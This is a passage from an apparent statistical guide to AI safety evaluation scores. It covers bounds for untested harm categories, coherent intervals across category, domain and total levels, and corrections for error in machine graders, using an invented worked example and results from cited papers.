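Predicting the score of an untested category requires treating whole categories as the exchangeable cases. *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration* (2024) shows that a conformal method can then bound the sum of the outcomes in a new group. If the five tested categories and a new one are exchangeable, including in their number of items, the probability that the new score is above all five is at most 1/6. The highest observed rate, 10%, is therefore an upper bound for the new score with a guarantee of only 5/6, or 83%. A 95% guarantee would need 19 tested categories.

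This bound is on the score a new category would get in a test, which includes sampling error. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) proposes a method for the underlying parameter, such as the category's true failure rate. The method builds a conformal set for the observable result, then works back to the parameter using a model of how the parameter produces that result.

A cruder argument shows why this is possible. Suppose testers have 19 categories of 50 items each, and the worst category had 10 failures. The chance that a new category has more than 10 failures is then at most 5%. A category with a true failure rate above about 21% would have more than 10 failures at least half the time. The chance of drawing such a category is therefore at most 10%, because otherwise the chance of more than 10 failures would exceed 5%.

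Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they combine clinical trials and want to predict the effect of a treatment in a new setting. Their usual approach assumes that true effects vary between trials according to a normal distribution, and calculates a prediction interval for the true effect in the next trial. For the invented evaluation, a conventional interval of this type is

4.8% ± 3.18 × √(3.65² + 1.93²),

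where 3.65 is the estimate of τ and 1.93 is the standard error of the average, both in percentage points. The upper limit is 18%. The lower limit is below zero, which shows that a normal distribution fits low failure rates poorly.

These intervals also have low coverage when there are few trials. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) attributes this to uncertainty in the variance between trials, which the usual formulas do not fully include. Its method draws many plausible values of this variance, draws an average effect for each, and then simulates a future trial. Across the scenarios examined, coverage was at least as good as with existing methods, and the intervals were usually only slightly wider.

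The uncertainty is large with five categories. Even if the rates were normally distributed, the observed standard deviation of 4.3 points would be compatible with a true standard deviation from 2.6 to 12.4 points.

### Are safety categories exchangeable?

All these methods assume that the untested categories differ from the tested ones only by chance. Choosing the tested categories at random from a complete list of harms would justify this assumption, but no such list exists. Instead, experts choose the categories themselves or take them from laws and company policies.

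The resulting bias could go in either direction. Testers tend to include well-known harms, and developers tend to train models against the same harms, especially once a benchmark has published its categories. The untested categories would then have higher failure rates than the tested ones. But testers may also choose categories where they expect models to fail, and then the untested categories would have lower failure rates. Adding more categories chosen the same way would not remove either bias.

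The interval also depends on where the category boundaries are drawn. If B1 were split into two categories, each with a 1% failure rate, the half-width for the population average would fall from 5.4 to 4.4 points, even though the test would cover no additional harm.

These are good reasons to treat the categories as fixed. The interval then describes a clearly defined quantity, and another team can check it by writing new items for the same categories. Without a random draw, it is unclear what population the wider interval describes, although it may look more cautious. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing office work, takes the fixed approach. It limits its conclusions to performance on its 220 tasks because they are not a representative sample of work in organisations.

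The drawback is that many readers will still take a low total as evidence that the model is safe in general. A sensitivity analysis can show how far that conclusion depends on which categories were chosen, without assuming they were chosen at random. One simple check is to recompute the average with each category left out in turn. The category average of 4.8% would be 3.5% without B3 and 6.0% without B2.

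Testers can also calculate how high an untested category's failure rate would have to be to change a decision. The failure rates of the five tested categories add up to 24%, so adding a sixth category with a failure rate of x makes the average (24% + x)/6. If the limit for the average is 8%, the model still passes unless x is above 24%. Experts can then discuss whether a rate that high is plausible for a particular harm, which is easier than discussing whether categories are exchangeable.

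For the rate in use, it is possible to allow for the worst case. If a share u of harmful requests falls outside the tested categories, and the model fails on all of them, the overall failure rate is

(1 − u)S + u,

where S is the rate for the tested categories. With S at 3.7% and u at 2%, the overall rate is at most 5.6%, before sampling error. Reviewers can estimate u from a random sample of harmful requests. If all of 300 requests fit the existing categories, the exact 95% upper bound on u is 1.0%, and the worst case falls to 4.7%.

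This works only for harms that reviewers can recognise, and a low share of requests does not make a severe harm acceptable. If an untested category is a serious concern, writing items for it is usually better than predicting its failure rate from the other categories. Fifty-nine independent items without a failure would support a claim that the rate is below 5%, while the five existing categories cannot support any distribution-free 95% bound.

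## How can the bounds at different levels be made consistent?

A developer who predicts or bounds each level separately can end up with numbers that seem to disagree. Readers may want three different things from a set of scores:

- The point scores add up, so the total is the stated weighted average of the category scores.
- The intervals are compatible, so the values they allow for the categories and for the total can all be true together. This is coherence between levels.
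- The interval at each level has valid coverage.

None of these guarantees the others. Zero-width intervals at the observed rates would be coherent but would almost always miss the true rates. Separate intervals that are each valid can still contradict each other in an unlucky evaluation.

When point scores don't add up, it is usually because the levels use different weights or estimators. If a report gave the domain scores as category averages (6.5% and 3.7%) and the total as the pooled average (3.7%), domain A would appear to have almost no weight. The partially pooled category estimates from earlier average 4.4%, so they don't match a total of 4.8% calculated from the observed rates. Reports can avoid these mismatches by calculating every level from the same category estimates and stating the weights.

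### Why interval endpoints do not add up

The normal 95% intervals for the five categories have half-widths of 2.1, 5.3, 1.0, 0 and 8.3 percentage points. Averaging their endpoints gives 4.8% ± 3.3, or 1.5% to 8.1%. Calculating the interval directly for the category average gives 4.8% ± 2.0, or 2.8% to 6.8%.

Both calculations are correct, but they are based on different assumptions about how the categories' errors are related. The average of the upper endpoints is the total if every category is at its upper limit at once, which is realistic only if the errors are perfectly correlated. The direct interval treats the errors as independent.

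If the errors are independent, averaging the endpoints gives an interval √p_eff times as wide as the direct one, where p_eff is the effective number of components from the section on sampling error. Here that factor is √2.7, or about 1.65. With 100 equally uncertain categories, it would be 10.

Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, study the same effect in forecasting, where regional forecasts often have to add up to a national one. Even if every outcome that a forecast allows adds up correctly, the percentiles reported for the regions need not add up to the national percentile. Using Australian tourism data, they compared the 95th percentile of the national total, found by adding up the regions first, with the sum of the regional 95th percentiles. Over 28 forecasting dates, the median gap between the two was 160% of the width of the national 90% interval.

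A total interval of, for example, 9% to 13% would contradict the same category intervals, because category rates within those intervals can average at most 8.1%. At least one interval would have to be wrong. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so this can happen by chance, but different weights, items or graders at the two levels are more likely causes. The direct interval of 2.8% to 6.8% lies entirely within the possible range, so it is consistent with the category intervals.

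### Simpson's paradox

Comparisons between models can also disagree across levels, even when each model's own scores add up. Suppose the testers give a new model the two categories of domain A with the numbers of items reversed:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20/400 (5%) | 4/100 (4%) |
| A2 | 8/100 (8%) | 28/400 (7%) |
| Domain A, pooled | 28/500 (5.6%) | 32/500 (6.4%) |

The new model does better in both categories but worse in the pooled score because 80% of its items came from the harder category. This is Simpson's paradox, not a sampling error, so more items in the same proportions would not remove it.

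The reversal is impossible if both models' scores use the same category weights, because lowering every rate then lowers the weighted average. With equal category weights, the domain score falls from 6.5% to 5.5%. The reversal is therefore a risk mainly when testers do not control the mix of items, for example in monitoring data from two products or when attackers choose which categories to try. A test with a fixed set of items can have the same problem if the software drops items that time out and the dropped items differ between models.

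### Combining the levels draw by draw

A simple way to keep the levels consistent is to simulate the category rates together, including any covariance between them, and calculate every other score from those rates within each draw, as in the multilevel models and bootstraps described earlier. The resulting distribution is coherent. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) defines a coherent distribution as one that gives positive probability only to values that satisfy the constraints between levels.

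Summaries of the draws still need not add up. If each category has its own uniform prior and the errors are independent, the posterior distributions give:

| Summary | Average of the five category values | Value for the category average itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 2.5th percentile | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 97.5th percentile | 10.7% | 8.2% |

Only the posterior means add up across levels, so a report that needs its point scores to add up should use them rather than medians. It should take the interval for the total from the draws of the total.

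The mean of 5.8% is a full percentage point above the observed category average because a uniform prior adds one failure and one pass to each category. This raises B2's estimate to 1.9% and B3's to 11.5%. Priors that look harmless for single categories can together noticeably change the total, even when the estimates are coherent.

When a score is not a fixed weighted average, combining the means of its parts may not even give the right mean. The rate in use multiplies each category's share of requests by its failure rate, and both can be uncertain. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, a category makes up 10% of requests and the model fails on 10% of them. In the other, the figures are 30% and 20%. The category's average contribution to the rate in use is (1% + 6%)/2 = 3.5%, but multiplying the average share by the average failure rate gives 20% × 15% = 3%. Calculating the rate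 within each draw avoids this error too.

### One joint region for all the totals

Simulation can give the most probable values for each score, but its coverage depends on the model or the bootstrap. Another approach starts from a joint confidence region R, a set of combinations of the five category rates that contains the true combination with at least 95% probability. For any score that is a weighted average of these rates, the analyst reports its lowest and highest values over R. This is called projecting the region onto the score.

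If the true combination is in R, the true value of every weighted average lies between its reported limits. All the intervals therefore contain their true values simultaneously with at least 95% probability, even if someone chooses the weights after seeing the results.

The simplest region is a box made from simultaneous category bounds. The exact upper bounds with a Bonferroni correction were 8.1%, 16.6%, 2.9%, 8.8% and 24.2%. Averaging these gives an upper bound of 12.1% for the category average, and using the item weights gives 7.7% for the pooled average. For the product with 60% of its harmful requests of type B3 and 10% of each other type, the bound is 18.2%, if the test's failure rates carry over to its users. Averaging the endpoints is correct here because the bound must hold even at the corner of the box where every rate is at its upper limit.

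An ellipsoid excludes such corners. For independent categories, it contains the rates pⱼ for which

Σ [(pⱼ − rⱼ)/SEⱼ]² ≤ 11.07,

where SEⱼ is the standard error of category j and 11.07 is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. Projecting it gives each score ± 3.33 standard errors. The table compares the two-sided half-widths in percentage points, using normal approximations and giving B2 the variance of a category with a rate of 1/52.

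| Method | B3 | Category average | What holds together with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 8.3 | 2.2 | Nothing beyond each interval alone |
| Box | 10.9 | 5.4 | The categories and all weighted averages |
| Ellipsoid | 14.1 | 3.7 | The categories and all weighted averages |
| Bonferroni over eight scores | 11.6 | 3.0 | The five categories, two domains and total |

The ellipsoid gives a narrower interval for the total than the box does, but wider ones for the categories. It relies on a normal approximation that is poor for B2 and B3, while a box can use exact bounds. If the testers know in advance which eight scores they will publish, correcting for only those scores is better than either projection for the total and nearly as good as the box for B3. The projections are more useful when readers will apply their own weights.

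### Reconciliation by projection

Sometimes the levels have separate evidence. For example, one team might test the five categories while another uses new items to estimate only the total. Forecasters combine such estimates by reconciliation, which adjusts them until they add up.

The constraints form a summing matrix H, which turns the five category rates into scores at every level. For category averages, its rows are:

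| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Domain A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain B | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full list of scores is y = Hb, where b is the list of category rates. For pooled averages, the first row of H would be 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, and the domain rows would change in the same way.

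Given eight separate estimates ŷ that may not add up, linear reconciliation calculates

ỹ = HGŷ.

The matrix G turns the eight estimates into five category rates, and H then rebuilds all eight scores from those. The adjustment is a projection exactly when GH is the identity matrix, as *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) notes. In that case, estimates that already add up stay the same. A common choice is

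G = (HᵀW⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀW⁻¹,

where W describes how uncertain the estimates are. Ordinary least squares (OLS) treats them all as equally uncertain and independent. Weighted least squares (WLS) uses their variances, and the minimum-trace method (MinT) uses their covariances too.

Suppose the second team estimates the category average at 3.0%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, while the first team's categories give 4.8%. Leaving out the domain rows, reconciliation gives:

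| | Separate estimate | Standard error (points) | OLS | WLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.0% | 1.1 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| A2 | 8.0% | 2.7 | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| B1 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| B2 | 0.0% | 1.9 | −0.3% | −0.8% |
| B3 | 10.0% | 4.2 | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| Category average | 3.0% | 0.7 | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Adding up is weak evidence that a set of numbers is right. Both results add up, but they differ by a point in the total and by 3.5 points in B3. WLS seems more reasonable for the total, since 3.5% is the average of 4.8% and 3.0% weighted by precision. Hu and Kang give a similar example in which two stores have expected sales of 40 and 60, but their manager sets the total at 85. Six defensible methods all give figures that sum to 85, but the first store's share ranges from 27.5 to 51.1.

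WLS lowers B3 the most because B3 has the largest standard error, although the second team may have learned nothing specific about B3. If that team used a more lenient grader, its bias would lower the estimated failure rate for the worst category after reconciliation. Partial pooling carries the same risk. Because of this risk, the unadjusted category bound should appear beside the reconciled one.

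Another weakness is that methods designed for unrestricted quantities can give impossible values for proportions and counts, such as the negative rates for B2. Comiskey (2026) warns of this in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, an unreviewed working paper. She instead derives the distribution of the total from those of its parts, assuming the parts are independent. She then multiplies the probability of each value u by exp(γu), choosing γ so that the mean matches a separate estimate of the total, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This reweights the possible values without adding new ones. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) instead takes probability from combinations of counts in which the parts don't sum to the total and gives it to combinations in which they do.

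An analyst can reconcile a whole distribution by applying the projection to every draw, as *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) describes, and taking intervals from the adjusted draws. These intervals have the right coverage only if the original distributions and the assumed covariances are accurate enough.

### Conformal intervals for data that add up

Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, combine reconciliation with conformal prediction, so that coverage does not depend on getting the covariances right. Their main method gives an interval for every node of a hierarchy, where a node is any single score, such as a category or the total. It works as follows:

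1. Divide the past cases into training, estimation and calibration sets.
2. Fit a prediction rule on the training set. Its predictions for the different nodes need not add up.
3. Use the errors on the estimation set to choose a projection matrix P, such as the WLS one.
4. Project every prediction with P, so that the adjusted predictions do add up.
5. On the calibration set, calculate the signed error (outcome minus adjusted prediction) for each node.
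6. For each node, sort its n calibration errors. For a new case, report the adjusted prediction plus the errors at ranks ⌊(n + 1)α/2⌋ and ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The method uses signed errors because they add up from category to domain to total just as the scores do. Absolute errors generally do not, since errors of +2 and −2 cancel in a total but their absolute values add up to 4.

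Each node's interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the prediction errors in the calibration cases and the new case are independent and identically distributed. If no errors are tied, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 2/(n + 1). The guarantee holds for any prediction rule and any P that leaves coherent values unchanged. A bad projection widens the intervals, but they remain valid.

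The guarantee applies to each node separately, not to all the intervals at once. The adjusted predictions add up, but the interval endpoints generally don't. For joint coverage, Principato and colleagues calibrate an ellipsoid around the full list of predictions. The ellipsoid's volume is never larger after projection than before.

Projection can narrow the intervals because the true scores always add up. Any part of a prediction that violates the sums must be an error, and the projection removes it. To prove that the separate intervals get smaller, Principato and colleagues also assume that the errors follow an elliptical distribution (a family that includes the normal distribution and some with heavier tails). A suitable projection then reduces the expected weighted sum of squared interval lengths or leaves it unchanged. If the true covariances are known, the MinT projection makes the expected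 squared length at every node at least as small as any other projection would.

They tested the methods on simulated hierarchies with 16 to 1,801 nodes. Each configuration had a million observations and 1,000 runs, with a coverage target of 90%. All the methods reached the target. The table gives an overall measure of interval length, the square root of the average sum of squared lengths:

| Configuration, by increasing complexity | No projection | OLS | WLS | MinT |
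|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 876 | 787 | 322 | 216 |
| 2 | 871 | 753 | 308 | 246 |
| 3 | 3,032 | 2,954 | 1,869 | 1,502 |
| 4 | 3,036 | 2,901 | 1,581 | 1,404 |
| 5 | 10,424 | 10,358 | 8,861 | 10,613 |
| 6 | 10,621 | 10,460 | 7,673 | 10,503 |

WLS reduced this measure by 15% to 65%. MinT did better in the four simpler configurations but made almost no difference in the last two, probably because it has to estimate so many covariances. The differences between the best and second-best methods were within the margin of error. All the data met the assumption of independent cases, so the experiments do not show how the method performs when that assumption fails.

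For safety scores, the cases would again be earlier models. Calibrating a 95% interval would require at least 39 of them, and the prediction rule and the projection would need separate earlier models. With few models available, OLS or WLS would be safer than MinT. Projection has no benefit if the predicted total is the average of the predicted category scores, because those predictions are already consistent. It could help if the developer has a separate way to predict the total, such as a short test with items from every category.

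### Consistent sets of labels

Some conformal methods called "hierarchical" deal with a tree of labels instead of numbers that add up. For example, a classifier might assign each user request to one of the five harm categories, and thus to a domain. A conformal set lists the labels that might be correct, and sets at different levels are consistent if they fit together in the tree.

*Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (Pérez-Jove, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches to identifying a computer's operating system from its network traffic. The 109,663 records are labeled at three levels: 12 families (such as Windows), 50 major versions and 88 minor versions.

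The level-wise method trains a classifier and sets a conformal threshold separately for each level. Its sets can contradict each other, for instance by including a version of Android while excluding the Android family, or by including a family but none of its versions. The projection-based method makes a conformal set only at the most detailed level, then includes every family and major version above a label in that set. This rules out contradictions. Over 50 random splits, the results were:

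| Target coverage | Method | Coverage for families | Average number of families in the set | Cases with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Level-wise | 90.0% | 0.92 | 23.7% |
| 90% | Projection | 96.3% | 1.06 | 0% |
| 95% | Level-wise | 95.0% | 0.99 | 30.4% |
| 95% | Projection | 98.0% | 1.20 | 0% |
| 98% | Level-wise | 98.0% | 1.11 | 39.5% |
| 98% | Projection | 99.2% | 1.38 | 0% |

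The average can be below 1 because some sets are empty. At 90%, at least 8% of the level-wise family sets must have been empty, and these account for most of the method's misses.

Much of the difference in set size comes from higher coverage, although Pérez-Jove and colleagues attribute it to consistency. When both methods cover the right family 98.0% of the time, the average set sizes are 1.11 and 1.20, a smaller gap than when both have the same coverage target. They recommend projection for automated rules, which cannot act on contradictory sets, and the level-wise method for human analysts who mainly need to know the family.

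den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, put labels from different levels in a single set. If a request could be B1, B2 or B3, the set can simply contain "B". Among sets that meet the coverage requirement, the method looks for the one with the lowest cost,

(number of labels in the set) + β × (number of detailed categories they include),

where β controls how much the user values specific answers over short ones.

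The method considers groups of labels that cover every category and never include both a label and one of its subdivisions. The invented evaluation has five such groups. One is the total alone, and the other four combine domain A, whole or divided, with domain B, whole or divided. A domain's probability is the sum of its categories' probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives B1, B2 and B3 probabilities of 35%, 30% and 25%, and the conformal threshold keeps labels with at least 20%. The detailed set is {B1, B2, B3}, with a penalty of 3 + 3β. The group with both domains whole gives {B}, with a penalty of 1 + 3β, so the method reports {B}.

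Choosing the best set after comparing them all could reduce coverage. To prevent this, den Hengst and colleagues take the largest nonconformity score across all groups for each calibration case and set one threshold from these maxima. If the target is 95% coverage, there is at least a 95% chance that all the candidate sets include the true category, so the chosen set also has at least 95% coverage.

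They tested the method on text, images and music. With 1,000 image categories and a 98% coverage target, it reduced the average set from 11.0 labels to 3.7 and achieved 98.8% coverage. But those labels covered 86 detailed categories on average, compared with 11 in the ordinary sets, so the shorter sets were much less specific. Without the correction for choosing a set, coverage fell to 93.2%. In a small study, the researchers themselves judged the sets and could tell which method had produced each one. Those who expressed a preference chose the mixed sets 57% of the time for text and 71% for images.

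The correction for choosing also applies to numerical bounds, for example if testers calculate several bounds for the same score and publish the lowest.

Projecting from the most detailed level works differently for numbers than for category labels. A request has one true category, which determines its domain, so 95% coverage for the category guarantees at least 95% for the domain. A numerical total depends on all the category scores, so an analyst needs joint coverage of the categories before projecting their intervals onto the total.

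## How does error in the grader change the bounds?

The intervals in earlier sections treat the grader's verdicts as correct. If the grader makes mistakes, the share of responses it labels unsafe can differ from the share that are unsafe, and adding items narrows the interval without correcting this difference. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.9% but the grader labels 3.7% of responses unsafe on average. The normal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 10% of the time with 1,000 items, and almost never with 4,000.

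### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it labels an unsafe response unsafe, and its specificity is the probability that it labels a safe response safe. (Papers about accuracy usually count correct answers instead of failures, which swaps the two.) If θ is the true failure rate, unsafe verdicts come from detected failures and from false alarms:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity).

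Solving for θ gives the corrected rate, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With an observed rate of 3.7%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is 1.9%. About 20 of the 37 unsafe verdicts in the invented evaluation would then be false alarms, and the grader would have missed about two real failures. Lowering the specificity to 0.97 reduces the corrected rate to 0.8%, and at 0.96 the rate is negative because the expected number of false alarms alone exceeds 37. Sensitivity matters much less here because nearly all the responses are safe. Raising it from 0.80 to 1.00, with specificity at 0.98, only lowers the corrected rate from 2.2% to 1.7%.

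Real graders can be far less accurate than this. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as safety graders on seven benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Among the nine general-purpose models in the main comparison, GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest false-alarm rate, 5.7%, and missed 25% of harmful items. Even that false-alarm rate is higher than the invented evaluation's whole observed failure rate. One of the benchmarks consists partly of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so false alarms are probably rarer on ordinary responses, but testers have to measure this on their own data.

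### Uncertainty in the correction

Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in these estimates. In terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m_unsafe]/J².

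Here p is the observed rate over n items, Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and m_safe and m_unsafe are the numbers of responses that people labelled safe and unsafe. J = Se + Sp − 1 is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

If the grader agreed with people on 196 of 200 safe responses and 45 of 50 unsafe ones, the corrected rate would be 1.9% ± 2.5 points. Uncertainty about the grader's specificity would account for 72% of the variance, and the sampling of the 1,000 test items for 27%. Grading an unlimited number of items by machine would reduce the half-width only from 2.5 to 2.2 points, while having people label another 200 safe responses would reduce it to 2.0.

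The normal approximation is poor here, as it is with other small samples. Lee and colleagues add a few invented observations to each count, which gives an interval from 0% to 4.4%. The uncorrected interval was 2.5% to 4.9%.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 human labels and a grader with error rates of 10% and 30%. They tried 21 true rates with 10,000 repetitions each. The uncorrected intervals had almost no coverage except at a few rates, while coverage of the corrected intervals stayed close to 95%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

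### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the machine's average directly. People grade a small random sample, the machine grades the same sample and a much larger one, and the estimate is

θ = human rate in the small sample + λ × (machine rate in the large sample − machine rate in the small sample).

With λ = 1, the estimate is the machine's rate in the large sample, corrected by the average difference between human and machine verdicts in the small one. With λ = 0, it uses only the human verdicts. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the machine's rate has the same expected value in both samples. An extension called PPI++ chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance.

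Suppose people grade 500 new items and find 10 failures (2.0%). The machine flags 19 of the same items (3.8%), including 9 of the 10 real failures. It also flags 3.7% of another 1,000 items. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.0 + 3.7 − 3.8 = 1.9%. The table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points. They use normal approximations, which are rough with only 10 failures.

| Method, with 500 human labels | 1,000 machine-graded items | Unlimited machine-graded items |
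|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| PPI with the best λ | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Two of the corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone, even with unlimited machine grading, because when failures are rare, the machine's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with their formula on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven graders they checked was accurate enough to beat a purely human evaluation. PPI++ avoids this in large samples by reducing λ when the machine's verdicts predict the human labels poorly. Here the best λ is about 0.3 with 1,000 machine-graded items and 0.5 with an unlimited number.

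With the sensitivity and specificity formula, unlike with PPI, the human-labelled set can have a different failure rate from the test. Suppose people labelled a set that was half safe and half unsafe to study the grader's errors. The grader would flag 46% of it, so PPI with λ = 1 would add 4 points to the observed 3.7% and give 7.7%. The formula would still give 1.9%, as long as the grader's two error rates were the same in both sets.

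### One correction for several categories

That condition often fails across categories. For example, a grader may recognise working malware more reliably than subtle encouragement of self-harm. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 in every category of the invented evaluation, but its false-alarm rate varies. The "common correction" below uses the overall specificity of 0.98 for every category.

| | Observed rate | False-alarm rate | True failure rate | Rate after the common correction |
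|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 4% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| A2 | 8% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| B1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | −1.1% |
| B2 | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | −2.3% |
| B3 | 10% | 1% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Pooled average | 3.7% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Category average | 4.8% | | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The common correction gives the right pooled average but the wrong value for every category. It makes A1 look half as dangerous as A2, when A1 is actually about one-sixth as dangerous. It also gives the wrong category average, because the overall specificity is weighted toward the categories with the most items.

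Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's error varied widely with both the subject and the model that wrote the answers. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. In mathematics, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology, it was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's.

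Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher. But when Fiedler used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the corrected difference was −33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, because dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model gave the right direction but overestimated the difference at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points also excluded the true difference.

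Comparing the grader's J between models can also fail to detect the problem. In mathematics, the two values of J did not differ significantly and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion if J is low or differs between models.

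Stratified PPI corrects each category, or stratum, separately, using its own human-labeled sample and its own λⱼ. The corrected category rates then combine into a total like other independent category estimates. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for averages, the variance of stratified PPI in large samples is never higher than that of ordinary PPI++. This guarantee applies only to the total, so a category with few human labels can still have a very wide interval.

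### Dividing human labels among categories

For a fixed number of labels, the variance of the total is smallest if each category's share of the labels is proportional to wⱼσⱼ, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the human verdict minus λⱼ times the machine verdict. Categories therefore need more labels if they have more weight or if the machine predicts the human verdicts badly. With the rates in the table above and unlimited machine grading, A1 should get 48% of the labels and B3 8% to estimate the pooled average, or 23% and 32% to estimate the category average.

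Under either target, the rule gives B2 no labels because it has no failures and no false alarms. But σⱼ is only an estimate, and the machine might be missing every failure in B2, so each category needs a minimum number of human labels. To bound each small category, people can grade every response in it. Grading all of A2, B2 and B3 takes only 200 labels, and the exact bounds from the section on small categories then apply, with no machine error to account for.

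Testers can also stratify by the machine's verdict. Suppose the machine flags 37 of 1,000 responses. People review all 37 and confirm that 17 are unsafe, then check a random 300 of the other 963 and find no failures. At least 1.7% of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, and with 95% confidence at most 2.7% are. Bounds for new items would also need to include the error from sampling items.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a finer version of this idea on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They hid the existing human labels and revealed only those each method requested. They got good results by dividing the items into ten groups by machine score, sampling each group in proportion to its size and averaging the human labels. With labels for a quarter of the items, adding the best fixed correction to this method reduced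 the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3% in the main comparisons.

Using a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest gave mixed results. A cautious version reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but for only one of eight preference configurations. For the 19 systems, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time. One reason is that the first batch both determined the sample sizes and counted towards the final estimate, which can bias it. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, although none of their tasks measured rare safety failures.

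### A statistical model of grader bias

The UK AI Security Institute takes a different approach in *Skewed Score* (2025), which models the tested system and the grader together. Its blog post *LLM judges on trial* explains that one coefficient can represent the difference between human and machine graders. For a safety test, a simple version is

logit(probability of an unsafe verdict) = μ + γⱼ + βM,

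where γⱼ is the effect of category j, and M is 1 for a machine grader and 0 for a person. If people would label 1.9% of responses unsafe and the machine labels 3.7%, β is about 0.67, which means that the machine's odds of an unsafe verdict are nearly twice as high.

Additional terms can measure whether a grader favours long responses or responses from its own model family. The difference between human and machine graders can also vary by category, with partial pooling as in earlier multilevel models. The posterior distribution then includes uncertainty about both the grader and the tested model.

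All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so the paper demonstrates the method without measuring the bias of real graders. A single β also compares only the graders' overall severity, so a machine grader that misses 10 failures and raises 10 false alarms would have a β near zero, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

### Conformal intervals for a single grade

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, use conformal prediction to estimate how far a machine grader's rating of one response may be from a human rating. They predict the human rating from the probabilities the grader assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, then use past errors to build an interval. They tested nine methods, each on 30 random splits, with a target coverage of 90%.

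The table shows results for one of the best methods, R2CCP, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. "Adjusted" means the ends of the interval move to nearby possible ratings, so 2.2 to 3.9 might become 2 to 4.

| Rated quality or dataset | Average width | Coverage | Coverage, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 0.69 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.62 | 89.6% | 92.8% |
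| CosmosQA (reasoning) | 2.96 | 85.9% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 2.15 | 85.1% | 86.9% |

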